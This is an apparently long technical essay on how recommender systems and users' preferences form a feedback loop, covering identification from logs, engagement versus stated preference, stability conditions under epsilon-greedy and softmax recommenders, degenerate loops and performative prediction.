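Each term multiplies the current item by an earlier one. If people react more warmly to a cooking video when the previous video was also about cooking, the first coefficient is positive. The log contains every u and y, so ordinary regression can estimate the coefficients, and a standard algorithm then recovers β, γ and C from them.

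Doubling γ and x while halving C would leave every reaction unchanged. Reactions can therefore show how fast the influence of content fades, but not how far a preference has moved in absolute terms.

The proof assumes that the influence of past content fades (all eigenvalues of β have magnitude below 1) and that the noise has zero mean and finite variance. The main data guarantee also requires the platform to choose each item at random, independently of earlier ones and with equal variation in every direction. Real recommenders are built to select items deliberately, based on earlier ones, and to favor some directions over others.

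Under these assumptions, Sattar and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as much data halves it. A model with p features per item and a memory of L items has p²L coefficients to estimate. In a simulation with p = 3 and L = 50, the error peaked at 500 steps, when the number of usable observations equalled the 450 coefficients, and then fell.

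The 2026 tutorial covers a more general measurement, whose guarantee requires roughly L times as many observations as there are coefficients, ignoring constants and logarithms. De Pasquale and colleagues put the usual number of features in an older type of recommender at 20 to 100. For example, 20 features and a memory of ten videos (L = 10) give about 4,000 coefficients, so the guarantee would require about 40,000 randomly chosen videos. Someone who watched 100 a day would need more than a year. The platform could instead combine data from many users, but only by assuming that they all have the same β and γ, and people differed widely in the laboratory experiments.

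The model also lacks an anchor to the initial preferences x0. Including x0 as a part of the state that never changes would violate the assumption that influence fades. Sattar and colleagues list the case in which some part of the state need not fade as an open question for bilinear measurements. The theory also doesn't cover biased assimilation, whose update rule is nonlinear.

A different error bound, proved in the 2024 paper, applies to feeds that are not random. It holds for a given sequence of items as long as the regression has a unique solution. The bound is tighter in directions where the items varied more. A related bound on prediction error is looser for items unlike those in the record. A model fitted to a narrow feed may therefore predict the next click well but fail once the feed changes.

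### When steering interferes with measuring

In the standard linear control problem, an engineer can get the best controller by designing the part that estimates the state separately from the part that acts on the estimate. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, prove that this fails when the measurement is bilinear, because each input both moves the state and determines how informative the next measurement is.

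The controller tries to keep the state near zero with little effort, so the result is not directly about engagement, but one of the examples carries over easily to recommenders. Suppose a recommender estimates that a reader is exactly neutral and so shows a perfectly balanced article, u = 0. The product u·x is then zero whatever the reader's opinion x, so the reaction contains no information about that opinion. The estimate stays at neutral, and the recommender keeps showing balanced articles.

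Sattar and colleagues also show that the estimation error stays bounded, whatever the controller does, if part of the measurement doesn't depend on the input and that part is enough to track the state. A recommender might get such a measurement by regularly asking people about their interests, with questions unrelated to the current feed.

### Correcting existing logs

No platform is likely to show its users random videos for a year, so analysts try to correct the logs they have. A common causal method, *inverse propensity weighting*, gives more weight to reactions to items the recommender was unlikely to show. Suppose the recommender shows a political video to 90 of 100 keen users, 60% of whom click, and to 10 of 100 lukewarm users, 20% of whom click. The log contains 56 clicks from 100 showings. Dividing each group's clicks by its chance of seeing the video gives 54/0.9 + 2/0.1 = 80 clicks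 from 200 people, or 40%, which is the rate the platform would have found by showing the video to everyone.

Weighting works only if everyone had some chance of seeing the video. If the recommender never showed it to lukewarm users, no weight can replace their missing reactions. The analyst must also account for whatever influenced both exposure and clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that unrecorded differences between users and sessions bias estimates from observational data, and that this bias is hard to remove credibly.

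Preference drift is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the whole history of what a person was shown. If a recommender chooses between two items at random ten times, each possible sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Weighting by inverse probability would then count each of the few people who saw the sequence of interest as about a thousand people.

Another approach is to model the choice itself by comparing what someone picked with what else was on offer. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tests whether such models separate taste from exposure. The researchers varied how often a small set of items appeared, or which items they competed with, and checked whether the fitted model's preference estimates for those items differed. A large difference meant exposure had affected the estimates. A model that passed this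 test would be a better record of taste, but the test would not show whether exposure had changed the taste itself.

### Engagement and considered preference

Even a platform that could predict clicks perfectly might not know what people want, because people sometimes do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or wants the bowl out of reach.

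Their model splits the user into an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective part still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call moreishness, that the item draws the user on to the next one regardless. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective part is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, then on average

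items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line comes from the part of the session the user wanted, and the second from the part they didn't.

Suppose v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. The user views 5 items and gains 10. If the platform finds content that holds their interest longer, with q = 0.9, they view 10 items and gain 20. If it instead finds more moreish content, with p = 5/6, they also view 10 items but gain only 5. Session length doubles in both cases, so a platform that looks only at session length can't tell the improvement from the harm. If p keeps rising, the benefit falls to zero when sessions reach 15 items, and beyond that the user stops opening the app.

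Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

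Tastes in this model never change, so engagement can mislead a platform even without preference drift. But the model assumes that the reflective part's judgement is what the person really wants, which is a philosophical choice that behavioural data could not settle.

### An experiment on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested how well engagement matches what people say they want. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported how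 it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about their opponents (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, but for politics, at least, more time did not mean that people were getting more of what they said they wanted.

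The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their answers and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore narrow a political feed further. A larger pool might give a different result, since the engagement-based ranking had supplied about half of these tweets.

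Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They rated one set of tweets at one time, so the experiment measured a gap between two signals, not a change in anyone's preferences.

### Surveys, retention and controls

Platforms can collect better signals than clicks. At the workshop behind the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, five of seven platforms said they already surveyed users about individual items. Few people see any given survey, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

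By January 2026, Meta was using such a model to rank Facebook Reels, its short videos. The company asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When its earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2% of the time. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

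The survey score is used alongside engagement as one of several inputs to the ranking, and a high score gives a video a "modest boost". The survey model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and users are surveyed only about videos that the recommender has already chosen. Even accurate answers would not show whether the feed had changed someone, because Ana and Ben would give the same honest rating to the same article on the tenth visit.

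Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, has a stronger theoretical case than session length. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective part of the user decides whether to open the app. Some long experiments also suggest that retention reflects harm that early engagement does not. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test in which some users had fewer quality rules in their ranking. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. But the experiment in *Digital Addiction* suggests that people may also return out of habit.

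In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two approaches by asking people how likely they are to return for more posts like the one they just saw. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The answers were better than engagement or two other survey questions at predicting whether people came back the next day. When a platform added predicted answers to its ranking for 14 days, retention and engagement rose. Even so, a return the next day is a much weaker sign of lasting benefit than continued use after two years.

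Explicit controls let users state preferences without waiting for a survey. In *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, Instagram announced on 10 June 2026 that its "Your Algorithm" tool now covered the main feed, Reels and the Explore page. The tool shows users an AI-written summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them ask for more or less of each. According to Search Engine Land, TikTok's Manage Topics tool offers broader categories, such as travel and current affairs.

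Such requests reflect considered preferences better than clicks do, but they may come from a small and unusual group. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop reported that less than 10% of users actively used controls other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible controls, so the number of people who state a preference depends partly on the interface.

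## One user and one recommender: where the loop settles

Ana and Ben saw the same articles whatever they clicked on. The effect of closing the loop is easiest to calculate for a recommender that measures the opinion x directly and can choose content at any point on the opinion scale.

### How closely the feed can follow the user

Let k be the slope of the recommender's response, so that when the user's opinion rises by 0.01, the content moves by 0.01k. If k = 0, the content doesn't respond to the user's opinion. If k = 1, it moves by the same amount as the opinion, and if k is above 1, it moves further. If k is negative, it moves in the opposite direction.

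Start at an equilibrium of the anchored linear rule and move the opinion away from it by a small distance d. At the next step, memory preserves βd of the displacement. The content has moved by kd, which adds γkd. The anchor hasn't moved, so it adds nothing. Hence

d(t+1) = (β + γk)·d(t).

The loop gain is β + γk, and the equilibrium is stable when this number lies between −1 and 1. For positive k only the upper limit matters. Since 1 − β = α + γ, the condition β + γk < 1 becomes

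k < 1 + α/γ.

The 1 in the limit represents a feed that shifts exactly as much as the user's opinion does. If the user has no anchor, this feed leaves their opinion where it is, and any exaggeration makes the equilibrium unstable. The ratio α/γ is how much exaggeration the anchor can offset. Memory doesn't appear in the limit, because it affects only how fast the opinion moves.

The table shows an example with α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7, an anchor at 0.3 and content at u = kx, for which the limit is k = 2.

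| k | Loop gain | Opinion settles at | Steps to halve a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.925 | 0.60 | 8.9 |

A feed that matches the user exactly (k = 1) leaves the opinion at its anchor, so there is no drift compared with having no platform. At k = 1.5 the loop is still stable, but the opinion settles twice as far from neutral as the anchor. In this example the settled opinion is the anchor multiplied by α/(1 − loop gain), so drift becomes large well before the loop becomes unstable. Recovery from disturbances also slows as the loop nears instability, which could in principle serve as a warning.

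For a user anchored at 0 with k = 2.5, which is beyond the limit, the loop gain at the neutral equilibrium is 1.075, so a small push grows by 7.5% a step. The growth stops because content can't go beyond 1 or −1. Once the feed reaches an extreme, it no longer responds to the user, the loop gain falls back to β, and the opinion settles at 0.5 or −0.5. Raising k past 2 has replaced one stable equilibrium with two stable ones and an unstable one between them. Such a change in the number or stability of equilibria is called a *bifurcation*.

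Real recommenders work from old data. If the content responds to the opinion of n steps ago, the displacement follows

d(t+1) = βd(t) + γk·d(t−n).

To find the long-run behaviour, suppose d is multiplied by the same number z at every step. Then z = β + γk/zⁿ. When β + γk = 1, z = 1 is a solution whatever the delay, and for positive k no other solution is larger in magnitude. Delay therefore leaves the limit on k at 1 + α/γ. Below the limit, z lies between β + γk and 1, so the user returns more slowly than without delay. Above it, z lies between 1 and β + γk, so the user also moves away more slowly. In the example with k = 1, a delay of ten steps raises the time to halve a disturbance from 4.3 steps to about 13.5.

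Retraining a reinforcing recommender once a day instead of every few minutes would therefore slow the drift but would not stabilize an unstable loop. Delay is more dangerous in a loop that counteracts drift, because a late correction can overshoot. For the same user, the largest magnitude of negative k that keeps the loop stable falls from about 11 without delay towards 2 as the delay grows.

### A recommender that counts clicks

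In the model by Rossi and colleagues, the recommender can't observe x and has only two kinds of article, for (u = 1) and against (u = −1). The reader follows the anchored linear rule and, like Ana and Ben, clicks with probability (1 + x·u)/2. A reader with x = 0.3 clicks on 65% of articles in favour and 35% of those against, while a neutral reader clicks on half of each kind.

The recommender first shows one article of each kind, in random order. From then on it tracks how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many of each the reader has clicked on. At every step it shows the kind with the higher click share (clicks divided by articles shown) with probability 1 − ε, and the other kind with probability ε. It breaks ties at random. This is an *ε-greedy* rule, a standard compromise between exploiting what has worked and exploring alternatives. Old clicks count as much as new ones,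 so the state of the loop includes these four totals as well as the reader's opinion.

In simulations, each run came to be dominated by one kind of article. Rossi and colleagues therefore calculated the average path separately for each kind, assuming that it had led from the start. While articles in favour lead, the average content is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε, which makes the feed a fixed one on average. The formula for a fixed feed then gives the average opinion in the long run:

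(αx0 + γ(1 − 2ε))/(α + γ) if articles in favour lead,

(αx0 − γ(1 − 2ε))/(α + γ) if articles against lead.

One of the paper's simulations uses α = γ = 0.15, β = 0.7, ε = 0.05 and an anchor of 0.3. According to the formulas, this mildly favourable reader's opinion settles at 0.60 if articles in favour lead and at −0.30 if articles against lead. Under a random feed it would settle at 0.15, so the drift from that baseline is 0.45 in either direction. Relative to no platform, the drift is 0.30 upward or 0.60 downward. The long-run click rate is 77% in the first case and 63.5% in the second, compared with 50% for the random feed.

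Both outcomes are stable. The opinion stays between −1 and 1, and a disturbance shrinks by the factor β = 0.7 at each step as long as the lead doesn't change. The recommender has moved the equilibrium, and the opinion keeps fluctuating around it, typically by about 0.09, because each exploratory article pushes it away. For example, when articles in favour lead, a reader who has seen only those for a while has an opinion near 0.65, and one article against lowers it to 0.35.

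These limits are averages for readers whose feed has already settled on one side. The simulated opinions cluster closely around them, but Rossi and colleagues did not prove that every run eventually settles on one side and stays there.

### Which outcome, and why the worse one can last

For a lead to sustain itself, the opinion that it produces must favour it. If articles in favour lead but the reader still settles below zero, the reader clicks more on articles against, and the lead disappears. Articles in favour can therefore keep the lead only if αx0 + γ(1 − 2ε) is positive. With the mirror-image condition for articles against, both outcomes are possible when

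−(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) < x0 < (γ/α)(1 − 2ε).

With α = γ and ε = 0.05, the range runs from −0.9 to 0.9, which includes nearly everyone. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, it shrinks to −0.45 to 0.45, and readers with anchors outside it always end up on their own side. Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of this second case for each anchor, and the results matched these boundaries well.

Within the range, early clicks can decide the outcome. As an illustration, after the two opening articles, the reader anchored at 0.3 has about a 13% chance of having clicked only on the article against, and about a 46% chance of having given both kinds the same number of clicks. An early lead may still be reversed. One of the paper's simulations began with a majority of articles against and ended with a majority in favour.

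Later on, the lead is much harder to reverse, mainly because of the recommender's record rather than the reader's opinion. Suppose the reader has settled at −0.30 and has seen 1,000 articles. A typical record would be 950 articles against, with 65% clicked, and 50 in favour, with 35% clicked. Two articles in favour in a row would bring the opinion above zero, but it would take about 95 in a row for their click share to overtake that of the articles against. With ε = 0.05, a run that long will practically never occur.

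The recommender also gets fewer clicks this way, 63.5% of those possible when it could have had 77%. Exploratory articles don't reveal the mistake because the feed has already turned the reader against them. Clicks on these articles correctly measure what the reader wants now, but they don't measure what the same reader would want after a different feed. Only a recommender that planned ahead would have a reason to give up clicks for long enough to find out.

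### Randomness as a remedy

A higher ε brings both outcomes closer to that of the random feed. For the reader anchored at 0.3, with α = γ = 0.15, the formulas give:

| ε | Opinion if "for" leads | Click rate | Opinion if "against" leads | Click rate | Anchors with both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% | −0.6 to 0.6 |
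| 0.40 | 0.25 | 52.5% | Not sustainable | – | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 50% | No leader | – | None |

At ε = 0.35 the negative outcome disappears for this reader, so early clicks can no longer send them to the other side.

The price is engagement. Going from ε = 0.05 to 0.20 cuts the drift relative to the random feed by a third, but when articles in favour lead it halves the clicks gained over that feed. Rossi and colleagues derive the exchange rate in general. For a reader anchored at 0, with drift D,

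extra click rate = ½ · ((α + γ)/γ) · D².

The exploration rate doesn't appear in this equation. It determines where on the curve the loop settles, but the curve depends only on the reader. The extra clicks are proportional to the square of the drift, so a platform that halves the drift gives up three-quarters of them.

A random feed also moves this reader, from 0.30 to 0.15, so it is a remedy only if the aim is to remove the extra drift that personalisation added. The calculation assumes a fixed supply of articles, and randomness can fail as a remedy when creators adapt to the algorithm.

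### The critical exploitation level

An ε-greedy recommender reacts as strongly to a tiny lead in click share as to a large one, so its average feed is a step function of click share. Exploration makes the step smaller but doesn't smooth it, so a reader anchored at 0 can drift to either side at any ε below 0.5.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, studied a recommender that shows each item with a probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted rating), where λ is the exploitation level. At λ = 0 all items are equally likely, and at a very high λ the item with the highest predicted rating appears almost every time. The recommender fits its predictions to all past reactions as if the user's tastes were fixed. In the model, however, tastes follow the mere-exposure rule, with no anchor and with a susceptibility γ(t) that shrinks roughly as ρ/t,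 where ρ is a constant. Lankireddy and colleagues justify the shrinking susceptibility with evidence that early experiences shape preferences most.

Each recommendation is random, and so is the noise in each reaction. To find where such a process ends up, they replace it with a differential equation:

1. They split each change in the state into its average, given the present state, and a random remainder that averages zero.
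2. The recommender's estimate and the user's preference both move in steps that shrink roughly as 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the average changes can still carry the state any distance. The sum of the squares is finite, so the accumulated noise dies down.
3. They measure time τ by adding up the step sizes. On this clock the random path comes ever closer to the smooth path of a differential equation.

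For two opposed items, u = 1 and u = −1, the average content is tanh(λx̂), where x̂ is the recommender's estimate of x. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 in the middle. The equations become

dx̂/dτ = x − x̂ and dx/dτ = ρ(tanh(λx̂) − x).

If the only places where these equations can linger are isolated equilibria, the random process ends at one of them with probability 1.

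At an equilibrium, the estimate x̂ equals the user's actual tastes x. A recommender built on the false assumption that tastes are fixed can therefore end up predicting them perfectly, so accurate predictions are no evidence that it didn't change them.

The preference must also satisfy x = tanh(λx). Up to λ = 1, the only solution is 0, and every user ends there regardless of their initial preference. Above 1, there are two more solutions. At λ = 1.5, for example, they are 0.86 and −0.86, and the user's early history determines which one they reach. The threshold at λ = 1 matches the loop-gain limit, because the slope of the feed at the neutral point is k = λ and the limit 1 + α/γ equals 1 without an anchor.

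An anchor raises the critical level. For the reader with α = γ and this recommender, the critical level would be λ = 2 with a neutral anchor. With an anchor at 0.3, the second stable outcome would appear only at about λ = 4.3. Both figures are illustrations based on the average feed.

For any set of items, Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is a single equilibrium if λ < 2/‖W‖², where W is the matrix whose columns are the items and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For two opposed items this bound is 1, which is the exact threshold. In general the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an example with three items the bound is also 1, but simulated users with different starting points still converged to the same preference at λ = 7 and to different ones at λ = 8.

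They also state that every equilibrium is stable, which can't be right. With two opposed items and λ above 1, the smallest push away from 0 sends the user to one side. The proof leaves out how the recommendations respond to a change in the estimate, which amounts to setting k to zero.

The ratio ρ compares how fast the user changes with how fast the recommender learns. In the simulations, it changed the path the loop took but not where it settled, much as delay slows a reinforcing loop without changing its limit. Settling can take a very large number of recommendations, though. The first thousand cover about 7.5 units of τ, and each further unit multiplies the total number of recommendations needed by about 2.7.

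Under heavy exploration, users with λ = 0 converge to the average of all available items, unlike anchored users. This prevents polarisation, but it also erases the differences between users' tastes.

### Interest that grows without limit

Researchers at DeepMind reached a bleaker conclusion. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let x be a user's interest in one item and allow it to be any number, however large. In the simplest version, every showing changes it according to

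x(t+1) = g·x(t) + b,

where g is the loop gain and b a constant. If g is above 1, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the equilibrium. With g = 1.01, the distance from the equilibrium becomes 2.7 times as large after 100 showings and about 145 times as large after 500.

When interest changes randomly, Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of degeneracy. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it passes any given limit at some point, even if it later returns, and *strongly degenerate* if it eventually stays beyond any given limit. They prove that showing an item repeatedly produces weak degeneracy if, roughly, interest above some level always has a chance of rising further and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. Degeneracy is strong if, in addition, the size of each step is bounded and interest moves on average up at high levels and down at low levels,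 by at least a fixed amount.

Strong degeneracy is the worrying kind, because the conditions for weak degeneracy are so mild that some well-behaved loops meet them. For example, a user with an anchor and normally distributed noise would eventually exceed any limit by rare chance, but would spend nearly all of the time close to the anchor.

The reader in the model by Rossi and colleagues meets neither set of conditions. The anchor keeps the reader's opinion away from the ends of the scale. With an anchor of 0.3 and α = γ, no article can raise an opinion that is already at 0.65. The bounded scale alone doesn't explain this. Jiang and colleagues extend their definition of degeneracy to bounded scales by stretching them to infinity, and the threshold user without an anchor, whose opinion kept approaching 1, also counts as degenerate under that definition.

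Whether interest grows "without limit" also depends partly on the units used to measure it. In their simulations, the click probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the user's interest, so doubling interest from 5 to 10 raises the click probability only from 99.3% to 99.995%.

In those simulations, the recommender showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a fixed amount, and the lack of a click changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Interests diverged fastest under a recommender that always picked the items with the strongest reinforcement, followed by one that knew the user's current interests perfectly, then two standard learning algorithms, and finally random selection. The feed soon narrowed to about five items under every recommender except random selection.

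In this set-up, interest in an item must eventually go to plus or minus infinity only if a click raises that interest. Jiang and colleagues say this must happen for every item, but they drew the change per click at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Clicks therefore lower interest in about half the items, which keeps pulling it back towards zero.

Randomness helps less here than in an anchored loop. Even under random selection, reinforcing interests diverge to infinity, only more slowly. Adding a little noise to the recommender with access to the user's current interests made those interests diverge faster, because the noise helped it find items with stronger reinforcement. Adding more noise then slowed the divergence.

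Jiang and colleagues' more reliable remedy is a constant supply of new items. If the catalogue is fixed and recommendations never stop, at least one item must be recommended infinitely often. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, the platform can cap how often any user sees any one item. Growth alone was not enough, because the recommender with perfect knowledge of current interests kept returning to the same items however fast the catalogue grew. Random selection and the algorithm that always tried new items first kept interests in check even when it grew more slowly. Capping each item also does little if the user comes to like the topic rather than the item, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they treat items as independent of one another.

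### What survives a change of rule

The table applies the main update rules to a feed with two opposed kinds of article.

| Update rule | Where the user ends up | What exploration does |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored linear | Between the anchor and the leading side | Brings the outcomes closer together |
| Mere exposure, no anchor | At 1 − 2ε or −(1 − 2ε) | Brings the outcomes closer together |
| Hedonic adaptation | At the anchor | Nothing |
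| Biased assimilation | Fully for or fully against, depending on the first leaning | Nothing |
| Additive reinforcement (Jiang and colleagues) | No limit | Mainly changes the speed |

Exploration fails under biased assimilation for a reason specific to that rule. Moving towards an article is the same as moving away from its exact opposite, so the recommender's choice between the two makes no difference. Users still split into two camps, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Under operant conditioning, there may be no equilibrium to calculate, since preferences in simulations by Curmei and colleagues kept swinging even when the feed stayed constant.

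Two outcomes are possible under several different preference-update rules, but the benefit of randomness depends heavily on the rule. Preferences stay bounded whenever each new preference is an average, but not when reinforcement adds up.

Rossi and colleagues also argue that if only clicked articles had an influence, instead of every headline, the bias could only be stronger. That depends on where the weight γ goes when the reader ignores an article. As an illustration, suppose it goes to the reader's present opinion. For the reader anchored at 0.3, the average equations then give outcomes of about 0.59 and −0.14, which are closer together than the 0.60 and −0.30 found when every headline has an influence. A random feed leaves this reader at the anchor.

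The restriction to two kinds of article is a more serious limitation. Rossi and colleagues defend it as a fair description of partisan news outlets. Davidson and Ye (2025) tested it in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* by simulating 500 anchored users over 1,000 steps with between 2 and 21 evenly spaced stances. With two stances, users moved to the extremes. With three to nine, opinions moved closer together, mainly because one mild item went viral, which requires many users. With 11 or more, opinions changed little.

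That result depended on how much weight the recommender gave to items popular with everyone. When popularity had less than half the weight, polarisation increased even with 11 stances, especially among users who began near neutral. The tests included a weight of zero, where users don't influence one another and the simulation is effectively 500 separate loops. Offering more stances therefore doesn't prevent drift to the extremes by itself.

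The reason is the kind of content that attracts engagement. With the click probability (1 + x·u)/2, anyone slightly in favour is most likely to click on the most extreme article in favour, so a recommender would pick u = 1 even if it could choose any position in between. If people engaged most with content that matched their views, it would pick u = x, which is the case k = 1, and the user would stay at the anchor. In the simulations by Davidson and Ye, likes followed this matching pattern, but watch time followed the same pattern as the click probability. They list as a limitation that even neutral users watch only about half of a neutral video. Whether a recommender pushes people outward may depend as much on how people react to content, the function g, as on how content changes them.

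Rossi and colleagues concede that their model has a single user, whose opinion only the feed can change. Real recommenders learn from many people at once, and friends influence one another. Rossi and colleagues cite studies of Facebook in which social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did. Curmei and colleagues add that audits of real systems have not found the strong extremism that theoretical models predict.

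## Guarantees that use only a bound on how strongly users respond

Most results for a single user depend on an update rule, and experiments have not established which rule is right. Other results need only an upper limit on how much users' behaviour changes when the recommender changes. If that limit is low enough, the loop settles under any update rule.

### Multiplying two gains

The basic result of this kind in control theory is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966. The *gain* of a system is the largest factor by which it can magnify a signal, with the signal's size measured over its whole duration. Two systems that are each stable alone form a stable loop if the product of their gains is below 1.

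Let g₁ be the user's gain, g₂ the recommender's, and w an outside influence that acts on the user as extra content would. Measure x and u as displacements from equilibrium, and write ‖x‖ for the size of x over time. Then

‖x‖ ≤ g₁(‖u‖ + ‖w‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ g₂‖x‖.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives, if g₁g₂ is below 1,

‖x‖ ≤ g₁‖w‖/(1 − g₁g₂).

A bounded disturbance therefore has a bounded effect, but the bound can be large. When g₁g₂ = 0.9, it is ten times the bound without the loop.

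For a user who follows the anchored linear rule, g₁ is γ/(α + γ). A recommender that shows u = kx has a gain of |k|, so the condition becomes |k| < 1 + α/γ, the same limit as for one user with reinforcing content. With α = γ = 0.15, the condition holds for every k between −2 and 2. Delay doesn't change either gain, so the guarantee holds for any delay, and k may vary from step to step as long as |k| stays within a fixed limit below 2. The condition is conservative for negative k because it depends only on |k|. Without delay, the loop is stable down to about k = −11.

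### A model that changes its own training data

Machine-learning researchers reached a similar condition by studying retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank expects a borrower to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Recommendations are another of the paper's examples.

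Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce while the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of prediction error, on the latest data. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model back. Whether retraining gets there depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity s limits the users' response. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the data move by at most s, measured as the least average distance by which one would have to shift data points to turn one data set into the other.
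- The smoothness L limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves by 1.
- The strong convexity m is the least rate at which the slope of the loss rises with distance from its minimum. A large m means a steep-sided bowl.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if sL/m is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. To see why, let A be the distance between two models, and let B be the distance between their replacements after retraining.

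1. The two models' data differ by at most sA.
2. At any given parameters, the slope of the average loss therefore differs by at most sLA between the two data sets.
3. The second replacement minimises the loss on its own data, so the slope there is zero. On the first model's data, the slope at the same point is at most sLA.
4. That point is a distance B from the minimum for the first model's data, so the slope there is also at least mB.

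So mB ≤ sLA, which gives B ≤ (sL/m)A. (If the minimum lies at the edge of the allowed parameters, the slope need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same result.) Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sL/m, so all of them approach the same point.

This is the small-gain idea again. The users' gain is s, and the retraining step has a gain of at most L/m.

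### Convergence with large drift

The proof that the limit is exact uses a very simple case. Users' average response is 1 + sθ, and the model predicts the average, so each retraining sets

θ(t+1) = 1 + sθ(t).

With squared error, L and m are equal, so the condition is s < 1. The model's prediction then converges to 1/(1 − s). The illustration below starts from a prediction of 1, which would be correct without feedback.

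| s | Prediction settles at | Retrainings to get within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 229 |
| 1 or more | Never settles | – |

Suppose the response is how many minutes a day people spend watching some kind of video. At s = 0.9, they end up watching for ten minutes instead of one, and the model correctly predicts ten. Convergence is therefore not evidence against large drift. The drift here is s/(1 − s), so the theorem rules out large drift only if s is well below 1.

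*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses watch time as an example of this feedback. The platform displays videos with high predicted watch time more prominently, so people watch them for longer. The extra minutes need not reflect a change in taste. In the equations from control theory, s combines the effect of content on the person, f, with its effect on the reaction, g.

Hardt's average response is c·q + s·θ, where q might be a video's quality and c is the weight of quality. Predictions then settle at c·q/(1 − s). If s is the same for every video, feedback multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so their order still reflects quality. If s differs between videos, the formula applies to each video separately, and a worse video can rank first even though the predictions are accurate. For example, with c = 1, a video of quality 1 with s = 0.5 settles at 2, while a video of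 quality 0.5 with s = 0.9 settles at 5.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable models are close to the model with the lowest error once users have responded. But the model with the lowest error is not necessarily the best for users. In one of their examples, with numbers chosen here for illustration, a model with parameter θ predicts a click probability of 0.5 + θ, and the user clicks with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ. The stable model predicts 64%, which is correct. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 75%, but the user clicks 67.5% of the time. Its total error is lower despite the overestimate because it makes the user's clicks less random.

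### When users respond too strongly or too abruptly

The condition is easy to break. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". One reason is that decisions often depend on a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can have a large effect.

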